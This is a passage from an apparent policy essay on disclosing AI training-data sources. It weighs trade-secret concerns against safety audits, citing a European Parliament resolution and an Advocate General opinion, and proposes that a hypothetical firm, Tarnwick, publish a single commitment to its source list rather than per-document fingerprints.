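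The European Parliament dismisses the trade-secret objection too quickly. It says in its resolution that merely informing people which third-party content a company used doesn't reveal a trade secret, yet it later asks for due account to be taken of trade secrets in records of crawling. A list of sources can be valuable because rivals don't have it. Advocate General Szpunar is more careful in his opinion on a Belgian law about payments to press publishers. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), he thinks a country may require online services to give publishers the information needed to work out a payment, if the information is limited to what is necessary and the publishers keep it confidential. The opinion doesn't bind the Court, but both conditions would suit a safety audit. Tarnwick's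 auditor needs to know which archive Tarnwick licensed, but not what it paid.

If Tarnwick published a fingerprint for every document, a competitor could compute fingerprints for the public web, look for matches and reconstruct most of Tarnwick's crawl. Tarnwick should therefore publish only the single code that commits it to the whole list.
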